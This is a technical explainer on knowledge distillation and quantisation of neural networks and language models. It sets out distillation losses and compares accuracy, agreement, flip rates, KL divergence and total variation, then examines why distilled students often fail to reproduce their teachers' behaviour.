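# When a smaller student model can faithfully replace its teacher

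## How a student is trained to stand in for a teacher

Knowledge distillation replaces a large machine-learning model with a smaller one that is cheaper to run. Engineers collect the large model's outputs on a set of inputs and train the smaller model to produce the same outputs. The large model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. In written testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) said that the major AI companies routinely distill their own most advanced models, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the same account.

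When a home-care agency has an open shift, it has to decide which of several hundred caregivers to contact. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) describes a production system that calls OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano for a yes or no on each caregiver. Wang trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 11,621 of the recorded decisions. The student agreed with a professional scheduler 88.8% of the time, compared with 86.6% for the teacher, and costs about a seventh as much to run.

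But the two models gave different answers on 77 of 880 held-out cases, and they tended to make different mistakes. The student approved 27.3% of the caregivers the scheduler would have turned down, compared with 19.9% for the teacher. It rejected 2.4% of those the scheduler would have accepted, compared with 9.8% for the teacher. An agency that replaced the teacher with the student would contact more unsuitable caregivers and overlook fewer suitable ones. The accuracy figures don't establish whether it would still be running the same system. They are also provisional, because one scheduler labelled 192 cases, which Wang reweighted to represent the 880, and the student had not yet handled live traffic. *LANTERN* (2025) describes other distilled models already in live use on a job site, where they rate how well a person fits a job.

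### Logits, temperature and the loss

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature. In ordinary use it is 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so that unlikely classes get a larger share.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, explain why anyone would want that with a picture of a BMW. A good model gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, and the gap between those two wrong answers is a clue to how the model generalises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher's logits for the three classes are 8, 4 and 0:

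| Class | Logit | Ordinary label | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 8 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.665 |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.245 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.090 |

The ordinary label records only that the picture shows a BMW. The teacher's probabilities, known as a soft label, also show how the wrong answers rank. At temperature 1, the wrong answers' probabilities are so small that a student could reverse their ranking with almost no increase in its training loss.

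To see how little it would cost, take a student whose logits are 8, 0 and 4. It is exactly as sure of the BMW as the teacher is, but it has the truck and the carrot the wrong way round. A loss computed from the ordinary label, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class, comes to 0.018 for this student and would come to 0.018 for a perfect copy of the teacher. It cannot tell them apart. The KL divergence can. It measures how far the student's probabilities $q_i$ lie from the teacher's $p_i$:

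$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

and it is zero only when the two are equal. For the muddled student it is 0.07 at temperature 1 and 0.15 at temperature 4.

The full distillation loss, in the form that Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write out, is a weighted sum of two terms:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\left(-T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i\right)$$

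with both sets of probabilities in the second term taken at temperature $T$. That second term is a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a quantity that depends on the teacher alone (and by the factor $T^2$), so pushing one down pushes the other down. The factor is there because the gradients from soft labels shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, and without it a change of temperature would upset the balance between the terms. In the example it turns 0.15 into about 2.5. The student now has a strong reason to move the truck above the carrot.

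At each training step, the teacher and student process the same input at the same temperature. The input comes from the distillation data, which need not be the teacher's original training data. The training program then computes the loss and adjusts each of the student's logits in proportion to the gap between the two models' probabilities for that class. After training, the student returns to temperature 1.

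The temperature and $\alpha$, the weight on the label term, both affect how much of the teacher the student copies. At very high temperatures, training amounts to matching the teacher's logits, including the strongly negative ones. Hinton and colleagues found that a student with only 30 units in each hidden layer did better at temperatures between 2.5 and 4 than at higher ones. They took this as a sign that a student too small to capture everything in the teacher benefits from ignoring the very negative logits. The label term pulls the student towards the correct answer even where the teacher is wrong. Hinton and colleagues kept it, at a low weight, because erring towards the correct answer helped. This is sensible if the aim is accuracy, but the label term works against copying the teacher, so Stanton and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero in their main experiments.

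In an early test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was trained to match the large network's soft labels at temperature 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the distillation data. The student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong, mostly because it had learned too low a baseline for that class. After they raised the baseline by hand, it got 14 wrong. The student had learned the shape of a 3 only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

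### Distillation for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Each step is therefore a classification with tens of thousands of classes, and the loss above applies directly. Training now also requires a source for the text so far.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues compare the main options in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). In token-probability matching, engineers train the student on a fixed body of text to match the teacher's whole distribution over the next token at each position. This needs the teacher's probabilities, which customers who use a model over the internet often can't get. The alternative, which Kim and Rush introduced in 2016, needs only the teacher's text. The teacher writes answers to a set of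 prompts, and the student learns to predict them token by token.

Wang's student learned in this second way, from one recorded decision per case, and the case shows what a single record leaves out. When Wang ran the teacher again on 150 of its own recorded prompts, it gave the same answer only 72.7% of the time. For many caregivers, then, the teacher's behaviour was something like a weighted coin, and the training data held one toss. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an article by an AI company, points out that sampled text estimates the teacher's distribution without bias and leads to the same objective as matching the distribution directly. That is right on average over many samples. It doesn't help much with the odds on a particular case that occurs once. (Wang also dropped recorded rejections whose reasoning named no hard conflict, so the student learned from a teacher whose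 record someone had tidied.)

Both methods train the student on text that somebody else wrote, but in use the student has to continue from its own. If it makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it then has to continue from a kind of text it wasn't trained on, which makes another mistake more likely. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the worst case from the older theory of imitation learning. With a small error rate $\epsilon$ at each step, the total error over $T$ steps (here a length, not a temperature) can grow as $\epsilon T^2$ rather than in proportion to the length.

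On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text. For each token in the student's answer, the teacher computes the probability it would have given that token, and the training program uses these probabilities to adjust the student. Thinking Machines compares the older methods to watching a grandmaster, who makes excellent moves but in positions a novice seldom reaches. On-policy distillation is closer to having a coach grade the novice's own moves.

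The grades measure how the teacher would continue from each point in the student's text, which can differ from whether it would judge the result correct. In one of the article's examples, a small student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and misses that the ice will melt. The teacher, which answers the question correctly when asked, gives low probability to the tokens that open the misguided phrases. It does not give low probability to the wrong final answer, because that answer is what one would expect after the faulty reasoning.

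On-policy distillation has become popular because it takes little compute. Thinking Machines cites figures from Alibaba's Qwen3 team, in which the method brought a student to 74.4% on a mathematics competition test with 1,800 hours of GPU time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920 hours. These scores don't directly measure how closely the student follows its teacher.

Versions of on-policy distillation also differ in how many of the teacher's token probabilities they use. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes versions that use the full vocabulary, only the $k$ tokens to which the student gives the highest probability, or only the token the student generated.

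| Form | Who writes the text | What the student receives at each position |
|---|---|---|
| Token-probability matching | People or the teacher, in advance | The teacher's whole distribution |
| Training on the teacher's text | The teacher, in advance | The one token the teacher produced |
| On-policy, full vocabulary | The student | The teacher's whole distribution |
| On-policy, top-k | The student | The teacher's relative preferences among k tokens |
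| On-policy, sampled token | The student | The teacher's probability for the token the student wrote |

Training on the teacher's text and sampled-token on-policy distillation give the student only a sample of the teacher's behaviour at each position, and the top-k version gives only part of the teacher's distribution. Song and Zheng note that when a sampled-token update lowers the score of a token to which the teacher gives low probability, it raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. If the student gives the teacher's most likely token almost no probability, that token's score barely rises. Even the full-vocabulary forms show the teacher's behaviour only at the positions that come up in training, which cannot cover every possible piece of text.

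The direction of the KL divergence also matters, since $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ are different quantities. Token-probability matching normally averages over the teacher's choices, which penalizes the student for neglecting anything the teacher does often. On-policy methods often use the reverse direction, which averages over the student's choices and penalizes it for doing what the teacher would rarely do. A student able to match the teacher exactly would score zero on both, but a smaller one has to compromise. If the teacher divides its answers between two quite different approaches, a student trained on the reverse direction may settle on one of them, so that each of its answers resembles the teacher's but the other approach is missing.

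IEEE's *Model compression* describes redundancy in large networks, which engineers can also exploit to make a smaller replacement. Pruning removes weights that contribute little to what the network computes, and quantisation stores the network's numbers at lower precision. In both cases, the original model serves as the teacher and the reduced copy as the student.

### The claim that knowledge is transferred

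In 2006, Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil trained a single small network to imitate ensembles, which are large collections of models whose predictions are combined. According to Stanton and colleagues, the small network matched or outperformed ensembles with thousands of models. Ba and Caruana showed in 2014 that shallow networks could become as accurate as some deep ones by imitating them, but were less accurate when trained on the original labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean added the temperature and the word "distillation" in 2015. They also tested the method on speech recognition. A single model identified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, ten models of the same design together identified 61.1%, and one student distilled from the ten identified 60.8%.

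They also argued that people tend to locate a model's knowledge in its parameters, which makes it hard to see how a model of a different shape could hold the same knowledge. If knowledge is instead treated as the mapping from inputs to outputs, they proposed, it can move from one network to another. They credited Caruana and his collaborators with showing convincingly that this transfer happens, but Stanton and colleagues have since disputed that conclusion.

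The claim was about a mapping, which covers every possible input, but the evidence for it was a count of errors on one test set, 74 against 67. These totals do not show whether the two networks failed on the same digits. The number of images that one network got right and the other got wrong could have been as low as 7 or as high as 141.

So when the buyer of a distilled model hears that it is "the same" as the original, the word could mean any of these:

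1. Equal accuracy. The student is right as often as the teacher.
2. Agreement on the data. The student gives the teacher's answer to each input in some set, including the inputs that the teacher gets wrong.
3. Agreement under changed inputs. The student still answers as the teacher does when someone deliberately alters part of the input, for instance the background behind an object in a photograph. Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, have this in mind when they call a student a "faithful replacement".
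4. The same internal computation. The student reaches its answers by the same steps as the teacher.

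## Equal accuracy, equal answers and equal probabilities

Equal accuracy and agreement on the data both come down to counting over a set of test inputs. Write $p(j \mid x_i)$ for the probability that the teacher gives to answer $j$ on input $x_i$, $q(j \mid x_i)$ for the student's probability, and $y_i$ for the correct answer. With $n$ inputs, the teacher's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j p(j \mid x_i) = y_i\right]$$

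where the bracket counts 1 if the teacher's most probable answer is the correct one and 0 if it isn't. The student's accuracy has $q$ in place of $p$. Agreement drops the correct answers and compares the two models' top answers with each other:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j p(j \mid x_i) = \arg\max_j q(j \mid x_i)\right]$$

Stanton and colleagues report agreement alongside the KL divergence averaged over the inputs:

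$$\text{average KL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)$$

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 on some yes-or-no question. Three possible students compare with it like this:

| Student's probability of "yes" | Same answer as the teacher? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.99 | Yes | 1.57 |
| 0.49 | No | 0.0008 |

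The student at 0.99 gives the teacher's answer with more confidence than the teacher had. An operator who sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer would no longer send this one. The student at 0.49 gives the opposite answer, even though its KL divergence from the teacher is close to zero.

A KL divergence of exactly zero guarantees the same answers (ties aside), and full agreement guarantees equal accuracy. If the KL divergence is small but not zero, some answers can differ, and if agreement is high but not full, accuracy can differ too. How many answers differ at a given KL divergence depends on how often the teacher gives its top two answers nearly equal probabilities.

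### How far accuracy fixes agreement

Suppose the teacher is right on a share $a$ of the inputs and the student on a share $b$. On at least $|a-b|$ of the inputs, the more accurate model is right and the other is wrong, and there they disagree. Agreement therefore can't exceed $1-|a-b|$. For the lower limit, add up the errors. The teacher is wrong on $1-a$ of the inputs and the student on $1-b$. Even if they share no errors at all, both are right on the remaining $1-(1-a)-(1-b)$, which is $a+b-1$. Each input has one right answer, so on those inputs they agree:

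$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1-|a-b|$$

Take two models that both score 90% on 1,000 questions. Each gets 100 wrong. If these are the same 100 questions, with the same wrong answers, the models agree on everything. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 200 questions and agreement is 80%. The two accuracy figures are identical in both cases. If the errors fell independently, one would expect about 180 questions on which exactly one model is right, so agreement of 81% or 82% is about what two unrelated models would reach. (Real models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so in practice unrelated models probably agree somewhat more than that.)

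Given their accuracies, the two caregiver-matching models that Wang compared could have agreed on anywhere from 75.4% to 97.8% of cases. They agreed on 91.25%. Since there are only two possible answers, one model was right and the other wrong whenever they disagreed.

The lower limit also makes agreement hard to interpret, because two accurate models will agree often even if they were trained independently. Stanton and colleagues consider three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%. The 75% model would therefore look like the better distillation of the 95% model if judged by agreement alone, although no distillation took place.

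They control for this by training another teacher independently, distilling a student from it by the same procedure, and measuring how often this unrelated student agrees with the original teacher. In a made-up example, the teacher's own student agrees with it on 91% of inputs and the unrelated student on 90%. Nearly all of the 91% then comes from both models being good at the task, and only the extra point is evidence that the student picked up something particular to its teacher. If the unrelated student agreed on only 80%, the same 91% would be much stronger evidence of this.

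The control requires a second teacher, and few people can afford to train a second large language model. A cheaper check is to compare the student and teacher only on inputs the teacher gets wrong, where the student can't match the teacher by answering correctly. This check is weaker because unrelated models may give the same plausible wrong answer.

### Flips in compressed language models

Quantised copies should be the easy case for faithful replacement, because the student starts with the teacher's own weights, stored at lower precision, and has nothing to relearn. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They compressed five chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, using six quantisation schemes, and ran the originals and copies on seven question-answering benchmarks. They also ran smaller tests of pruning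 and of longer written answers. For each copy, they recorded the change in accuracy and the percentage of flips, meaning answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

For most combinations, accuracy stayed within one point of the original. The percentage of flips was much larger than the change in accuracy, reaching 13.6% in one case. The benchmarks include MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects; PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

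| Model and precision | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat, 8-bit weights (GPTQ) | MMLU | +0.08 | 0.60% |
| Llama 2 7B chat, 4-bit | PIQA | 0.00 | 6.09% |
| Llama 2 70B chat, 4-bit | MMLU | −0.78 | 5.65% |
| Llama 2 70B, 8-bit | GSM8K | −0.30 | 14.25% |
| Command R+, 8-bit | GSM8K | 0.00 | 12.43% |

On PIQA's 1,838 questions, the 4-bit copy of Llama 2 7B lost 56 correct answers and gained 56 others, so its accuracy did not change. The GPTQ copy shows that a close match is possible, but accuracy alone could not have distinguished it from the other copies.

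It is surprising that gains and losses balance so well. When compression changes a right answer to a four-option question, the new answer must be wrong, but when it changes a wrong answer, the new one has only about a one-in-three chance of being right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the top margin, the gap in probability between the model's top two options. The margin was wider on questions that the original model got right (for Llama 2 70B on MMLU, it averaged 0.758, against 0.434 on questions it got wrong), so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily.

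By their figures for the 4-bit copy of that model, the original got 632 of every 1,000 questions right and 368 wrong. Compression changed 5.0% of the right answers, which is 32 questions, and 13.2% of the wrong ones, which is 49. About half of the 49 changed to the right option. That is more than one in three because the three remaining options weren't equally likely to begin with. The copy lost 32 correct answers and gained about 24, so its accuracy fell by about 8 in 1,000, although 81 answers changed. About 24 of the 81 went from one wrong option to another. These don't count as flips, but they do lower agreement, which is about 92% here.

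One objection is that most of these changes happen where the original model was close to guessing, so little of value is lost. Dutta and colleagues partly agree, writing that if the benchmark closely resembles the job, accuracy may be enough, and a high flip rate is only a warning that behaviour differs. They also used GPT-4 to grade longer conversations for visible harm. With 4-bit quantisation, the score of Llama 2 70B fell from 7.43 to 7.02 out of 10. Several compressed copies of the smaller models scored higher than their originals, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the grading.

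The researchers' own reading of the replies is subjective but makes the differences easy to see. Asked what happens to a satellite in a circular orbit if its speed decreases, the original Llama 2 70B answered that the orbital radius and period both increase. The 8-bit copy answered that the radius decreases and the period increases, and the 4-bit copy answered that the radius decreases and the period stays the same. All three replies included an explanation based on physics.

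Later work suggests that the pattern is general among compressed models. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered 1,707 comparisons from published test results. Each compared a compressed model with its baseline on one task, and the models ranged from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median flip rate was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

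The same cancellation matters when choosing between two compressed copies. Singh compared two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, made with different quantisation methods, on GSM8K. They scored 74.28% and 73.70%, but on 17.66% of the problems one was right and the other wrong. This was the most extreme of eight such comparisons. In five of the eight, a different random draw of the text used to calibrate the quantisation was enough to change which method scored higher. Readers of compression papers can rarely check for this. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none came with the question-by-question answers for the tasks in the claim.

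A flip rate of zero can also mislead. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) tested five models at six levels of precision on four benchmarks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 62.2% at every level of precision, with no flips. The lower-precision copies matched their originals because both answered "true" to every question, which was correct for 62.2% of them.

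### From changed probabilities to changed answers

On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.981 between flips and KL divergence across their models and quantisation schemes. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) shows how far a low KL divergence can be trusted to mean few changed answers. The study covers 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 open models. Felicio gives each copy and its original the same text and measures the fraction of positions at which their most probable next tokens differ, without reference to a correct answer.

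The number of changed tokens grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. If compression shifts the logits by a small amount $\epsilon$, the gap between the two leading tokens shifts in proportion to $\epsilon$, but the KL divergence grows as $\epsilon^2$. Cutting the divergence to a quarter therefore halves only the number of changed tokens. Felicio found this pattern in models that their developers had trained with quantisation in mind. Their KL divergence was 0.29 to 0.57 times that from ordinary quantisation, but the number of changed tokens was still 0.55 to 0.77 times as high.

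The size of the effect also varied fourfold between models and kinds of text. Most of that variation comes from averaging the KL divergence over tokens, because texts with the same average can have different numbers of changed tokens. For example, 100 tokens with a divergence of 0.01 each have the same average as 100 tokens where four have 0.25 each and the rest have none. By the square-root rule, the number of changed tokens is proportional to 100 × √0.01 = 10 in the first text and 4 × √0.25 = 2 in the second. Mathematics problems resemble the second text, because a model is nearly certain of most tokens in a solution and the divergence is concentrated in a few of them.

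Another distance avoids the problem. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j |p_j - q_j|$$

Total variation is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In Felicio's copies, the rate of changed top tokens was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of the ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.05 thus meant that about 5% of the top tokens had changed. Felicio also compared pairs of copies across different models and texts, leaving out pairs with nearly equal rates of changed tokens. The copy with the lower KL divergence had more changed tokens in 11% of these pairs, while the copy with the lower total variation had more in 1%. When the copies came from the same model and were tested on the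 same text, KL divergence put them in the wrong order only 0.2% of the time.

This near-equality does not always hold. The student at 0.99 in the opening example gives the same answer as its teacher but has a total variation of 0.48 from it. Felicio explains the near-equality by arguing that compression disturbs the logits much as random noise would. Felicio did not test distillation, and a distilled student may differ from its teacher more systematically, for instance by being overconfident everywhere.

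The distance also has to be measured on the probabilities that determine the answer. Qamar and colleagues found that 4-bit quantisation changed the accuracy of Teuken-7B on PIQA from 68.9% to 68.7%, with 4.84% flips and a total variation of 0.56. This large total variation may not mean that the probabilities of the answers changed much. On MMLU, the same model had a total variation of 0.541 and 4.58% flips, while Mistral-7B had a total variation of only 0.030 but more flips, 6.08%. The likely reason is that they took the probabilities from the single token after the prompt, over the whole vocabulary, but counted flips by scoring the complete answer options. Probability can move between a space and a line break without favouring any option. They prove that merging tokens into answers cannot increase total variation, so 0.56 is an upper limit on the total variation for any grouping of those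 tokens.

Even agreement on tokens may be only weakly related to accuracy on problems. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B by two methods until both copies had a KL divergence of 0.10 on GSM8K and nearly the same rate of changed tokens. One copy lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. The bounds derived earlier still hold, because they apply when agreement and accuracy are counted over the same items, and here agreement is counted over tokens and accuracy over problems. A solution has many tokens, and a few changes in the wrong places can make its answer wrong.

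### Comparing whole responses

For text of any length, small differences add up. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over responses that the teacher writes:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,q(y \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

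An average of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over a 500-token response. Disagreements also add up. If teacher and student agree on 99% of tokens and their disagreements are independent, they will write the same 200-token response only about 13% of the time, even when both always choose their most probable token. After the first difference, they are continuing different texts, so comparing them position by position no longer means much.

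A common workaround is to compare the finished texts. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) used three methods to distill Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models into students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which they tested on 19 tasks. They measured agreement on final answers and compared the written reasoning using BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the runs of words two texts share. They took the BLEU score as a measure of how faithfully the student reproduces the teacher's reasoning.

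Distillation brought the students' wording closer to the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did, but closeness of wording hardly predicted how well a student performed. The rank correlations between the two ranged from −0.25 to 0.01 on six mathematics tests and from −0.13 to 0.30 on five instruction-following tests, and none was statistically significant. On the mathematics tests, the correlations between closeness of wording and agreement on the final answer ranged from −0.63 to −0.09. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that distillation can raise accuracy without preserving the way the teacher reasons.

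It matters what "performance" means here. If the teacher is almost always right, the student's agreement with it nearly equals the student's accuracy, and the bounds force the two to rise together, so a negative correlation between agreement and plain accuracy would be very surprising. The paper's text describes two neighbouring correlations as correlations with the student's improvement. If "performance" also means improvement, the students that gained most from distillation weren't the ones that ended up closest to the teacher. This doesn't show how close any of them were, because the correlation could be zero even if every student copied its teacher well.

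Word overlap is also a doubtful measure of reasoning. Suppose the teacher writes "She had 12 apples, gave away 5 and has 7 left". A student that writes "She had 12 apples, gave away 5 and has 17 left" shares ten of the eleven words but gets the sum wrong, while one that writes "Take 5 from 12 to get 7" does the same sum correctly but shares only the three numbers. Ramesh and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between BLEU and a second measure, which turns each text into a list of numbers (a sentence embedding) and compares the lists. Embeddings are better at recognising a paraphrase, but texts on the same subject get similar embeddings even if one contains a wrong step, so the high correlation doesn't establish that either measure tracks reasoning.

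Both measures also compare just one text with another, but a language model that samples its responses can answer the same question in different ways. Suppose people ask what to cook tonight, and the teacher suggests soup 50% of the time, curry 30% and an omelette 20%. One student is an exact copy of the teacher, and another always suggests soup.

| | Soup | Curry | Omelette | Chance of matching one sampled teacher response | Total variation from the teacher |
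|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | |
| Exact copy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 38% | 0 |
| Soup only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |

The exact copy matches a sampled teacher response with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The student that only suggests soup matches it half the time, so a test on single responses ranks that student above a perfect replica. Both students get a perfect score on a test that compares each model's most probable response with the teacher's. Only the proportions over many responses show that the soup-only student never suggests curry.

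Comparing the proportions means sampling many responses from each model to the same prompt, sorting them by what they recommend, and measuring the total variation distance between the two sets of shares. Someone has to decide which texts count as the same recommendation. Qamar and colleagues prove that coarse sorting can hide a real difference between the underlying distributions but can't create one. Too small a sample, however, can make identical distributions look different.

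Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, looked at whole responses from small and rather old models. They distilled GPT-2 into ten DistilGPT2 students on biomedical questions, training each student on one sampled teacher response per question. The students' responses were noticeably less varied than the teacher's, though the loss of variety was milder than in the soup-only student. Cui and Pei attribute this loss to the single sample per question.

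This narrowing doesn't always happen, though. In another experiment, Cui and Pei gave 20 students the same fixed teacher outputs and the same starting weights, then sampled 20 responses from the teacher and from each student. The students' responses varied about as much as the teacher's, if anything slightly more. It isn't clear why the two experiments gave different results.

Training on five responses per question instead of one raised the $R^2$ between the teacher's variability and the student's from 0.071 to 0.138. Both values are low, and Cui and Pei's baseline, a directly fine-tuned model, reached 0.151. Two methods that also combined the responses did slightly better, but the higher $R^2$ of the two was only 0.152.

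These results also rely on sentence embeddings, specifically their average and spread across the sampled responses. Both can stay nearly the same when the model's recommendations change. A student that suggested omelettes 30% of the time and curry 20% might have much the same average and spread as the teacher, even though at least one person in ten would get a different suggestion.

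## Why students fail to match their teachers

A student much smaller than its teacher may lack the capacity to copy it. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, used this to explain why larger and more accurate models often failed to make better teachers. In self-distillation, the student has enough capacity because it has the same architecture as the teacher, and it would match the teacher exactly if it had the same weights. Yet Stanton and colleagues found that such students disagreed with their teachers on more than a fifth of the test photographs in a standard classification task. When they doubled the depth of students distilled from groups of networks, agreement rose by only 2 or 3 points.

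Researchers already knew that a self-distilled student can be more accurate than its teacher, which a perfect copy could not be. But they mostly judged distillation by the student's accuracy. Stanton and colleagues measured fidelity, which is how closely the student matches the teacher, separately from generalisation, which is accuracy on new inputs. They then considered two main explanations for the mismatch. The first, which they call an identifiability problem, is that the distillation data may not fully determine the teacher's behaviour, so many different students can match its outputs on those inputs but differ from it on others. The second is an optimisation problem, in which training may fail to find a matching student even though one exists.

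Measuring agreement between student and teacher on the distillation data can show whether the data or the training causes the mismatch. If the data are the cause, the student will match the teacher on those inputs but differ from it on new ones. If training is the cause, the student will already differ from the teacher on the inputs it trained on. The evidence suggests that both contribute.

### Giving the student more to copy

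More data solved the problem for small networks. Stanton and colleagues trained a LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, on only 200 MNIST images, so that it got about 85% of the test digits right. With the full training set, every network would have scored above 99%, so any two would have agreed on at least 98% of the digits. They then distilled the teacher into another LeNet-5, using all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 697,932 more from a larger set of handwritten characters. The student and teacher agreed on more than 99% of the test digits. Since the teacher was wrong on about 15%, the student must have given the same wrong answer on at least 14% of all the digits.

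The same approach helped much less with a ResNet-56, an image network with 56 layers, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With up to 50,000 artificial photographs from an image generator added to the distillation data, agreement between student and teacher on test images improved but stayed below 80%.

Another experiment compared ways of altering the photographs during distillation. The teacher was an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks, and the student was a single ResNet-56. With random crops and horizontal flips, agreement between them reached 84.5%. The best method, mixup, reached 86% by blending two photographs in random proportions and training the student on the teacher's output for the blend. Adding random noise or unrelated photographs of house numbers lowered agreement. In the control with an unrelated teacher, agreement was often nearly as high, so most of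 the 86% probably isn't evidence of copying.

The student may have needed different data rather than more. A teacher gives almost perfect, highly confident answers on its own training images, and those answers may reveal little about how it behaves on new ones. To test this, Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training set in half and trained teachers on one half. Students distilled on the unseen half agreed with the teacher more than students distilled on the teacher's half, though they were less accurate. Using both halves worked best, but the highest agreement was only about 85%.

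### Agreement on the distillation data

With only crops and flips, the ResNet-56 students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the distillation data but disagreed with them on test images. This is what the identifiability explanation predicts. Adding more varied data, the obvious remedy, made the distillation data harder to match. With the 50,000 artificial photographs, agreement on the distillation data fell to 95% in self-distillation. With random rotations, vertical flips or colour changes, it was between 80% and 90%, and with all three together it fell to 60%.

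The students trained with all three had higher test agreement than some students that matched the teacher better on the distillation data. A student can learn more about the teacher from more varied images, even if it learns each one less exactly. Fixing the data problem therefore makes the optimisation problem harder.

To study optimisation more closely, Stanton and colleagues tested self-distillation with ResNet-20, a smaller network that could not match its teacher on the distillation data even with crops and flips. They replaced batch normalisation, a component whose running statistics can make two networks with identical weights give different answers. After 300 epochs (passes through the data), the student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of the distillation data. After 5,000 epochs it agreed on 83.3%, but only about 2 points of that gain came after the first 1,000 epochs. Adam, another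 common optimiser, did worse.

### Starting the student partway to the teacher

These results leave open whether longer training or a better optimiser would eventually find the match. The decisive test was to start the student closer to it. Write $\theta_t$ for the teacher's final weights and $\theta_r$ for a set of random weights. The student started from a mixture of them,

$$\theta_s = \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_r$$

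and then trained as before. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary distillation from a random start, and at $\lambda = 1$ the student starts as a perfect copy.

When $\lambda$ was 0.25 or less, the trained student still disagreed with the teacher on a substantial share of the data. At 0.375, the distillation loss dropped sharply to its lowest possible value and agreement rose to nearly 100%, and both stayed there for larger values of $\lambda$. If the loss is pictured as a landscape, training moves downhill, and the teacher's weights lie at the bottom of the deepest valley. A student that starts at 0.375 descends into that valley, while one that starts at 0.25 descends into another valley with a higher floor.

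The architecture and the data were the same throughout, so neither prevented a match, yet training from an ordinary start failed to reach one. This is strong evidence for the optimisation explanation in this setting, but it doesn't provide a practical method. Anyone who can start a same-sized student from the teacher's final weights already has the teacher, and a student of a different shape has no corresponding weights to start from.

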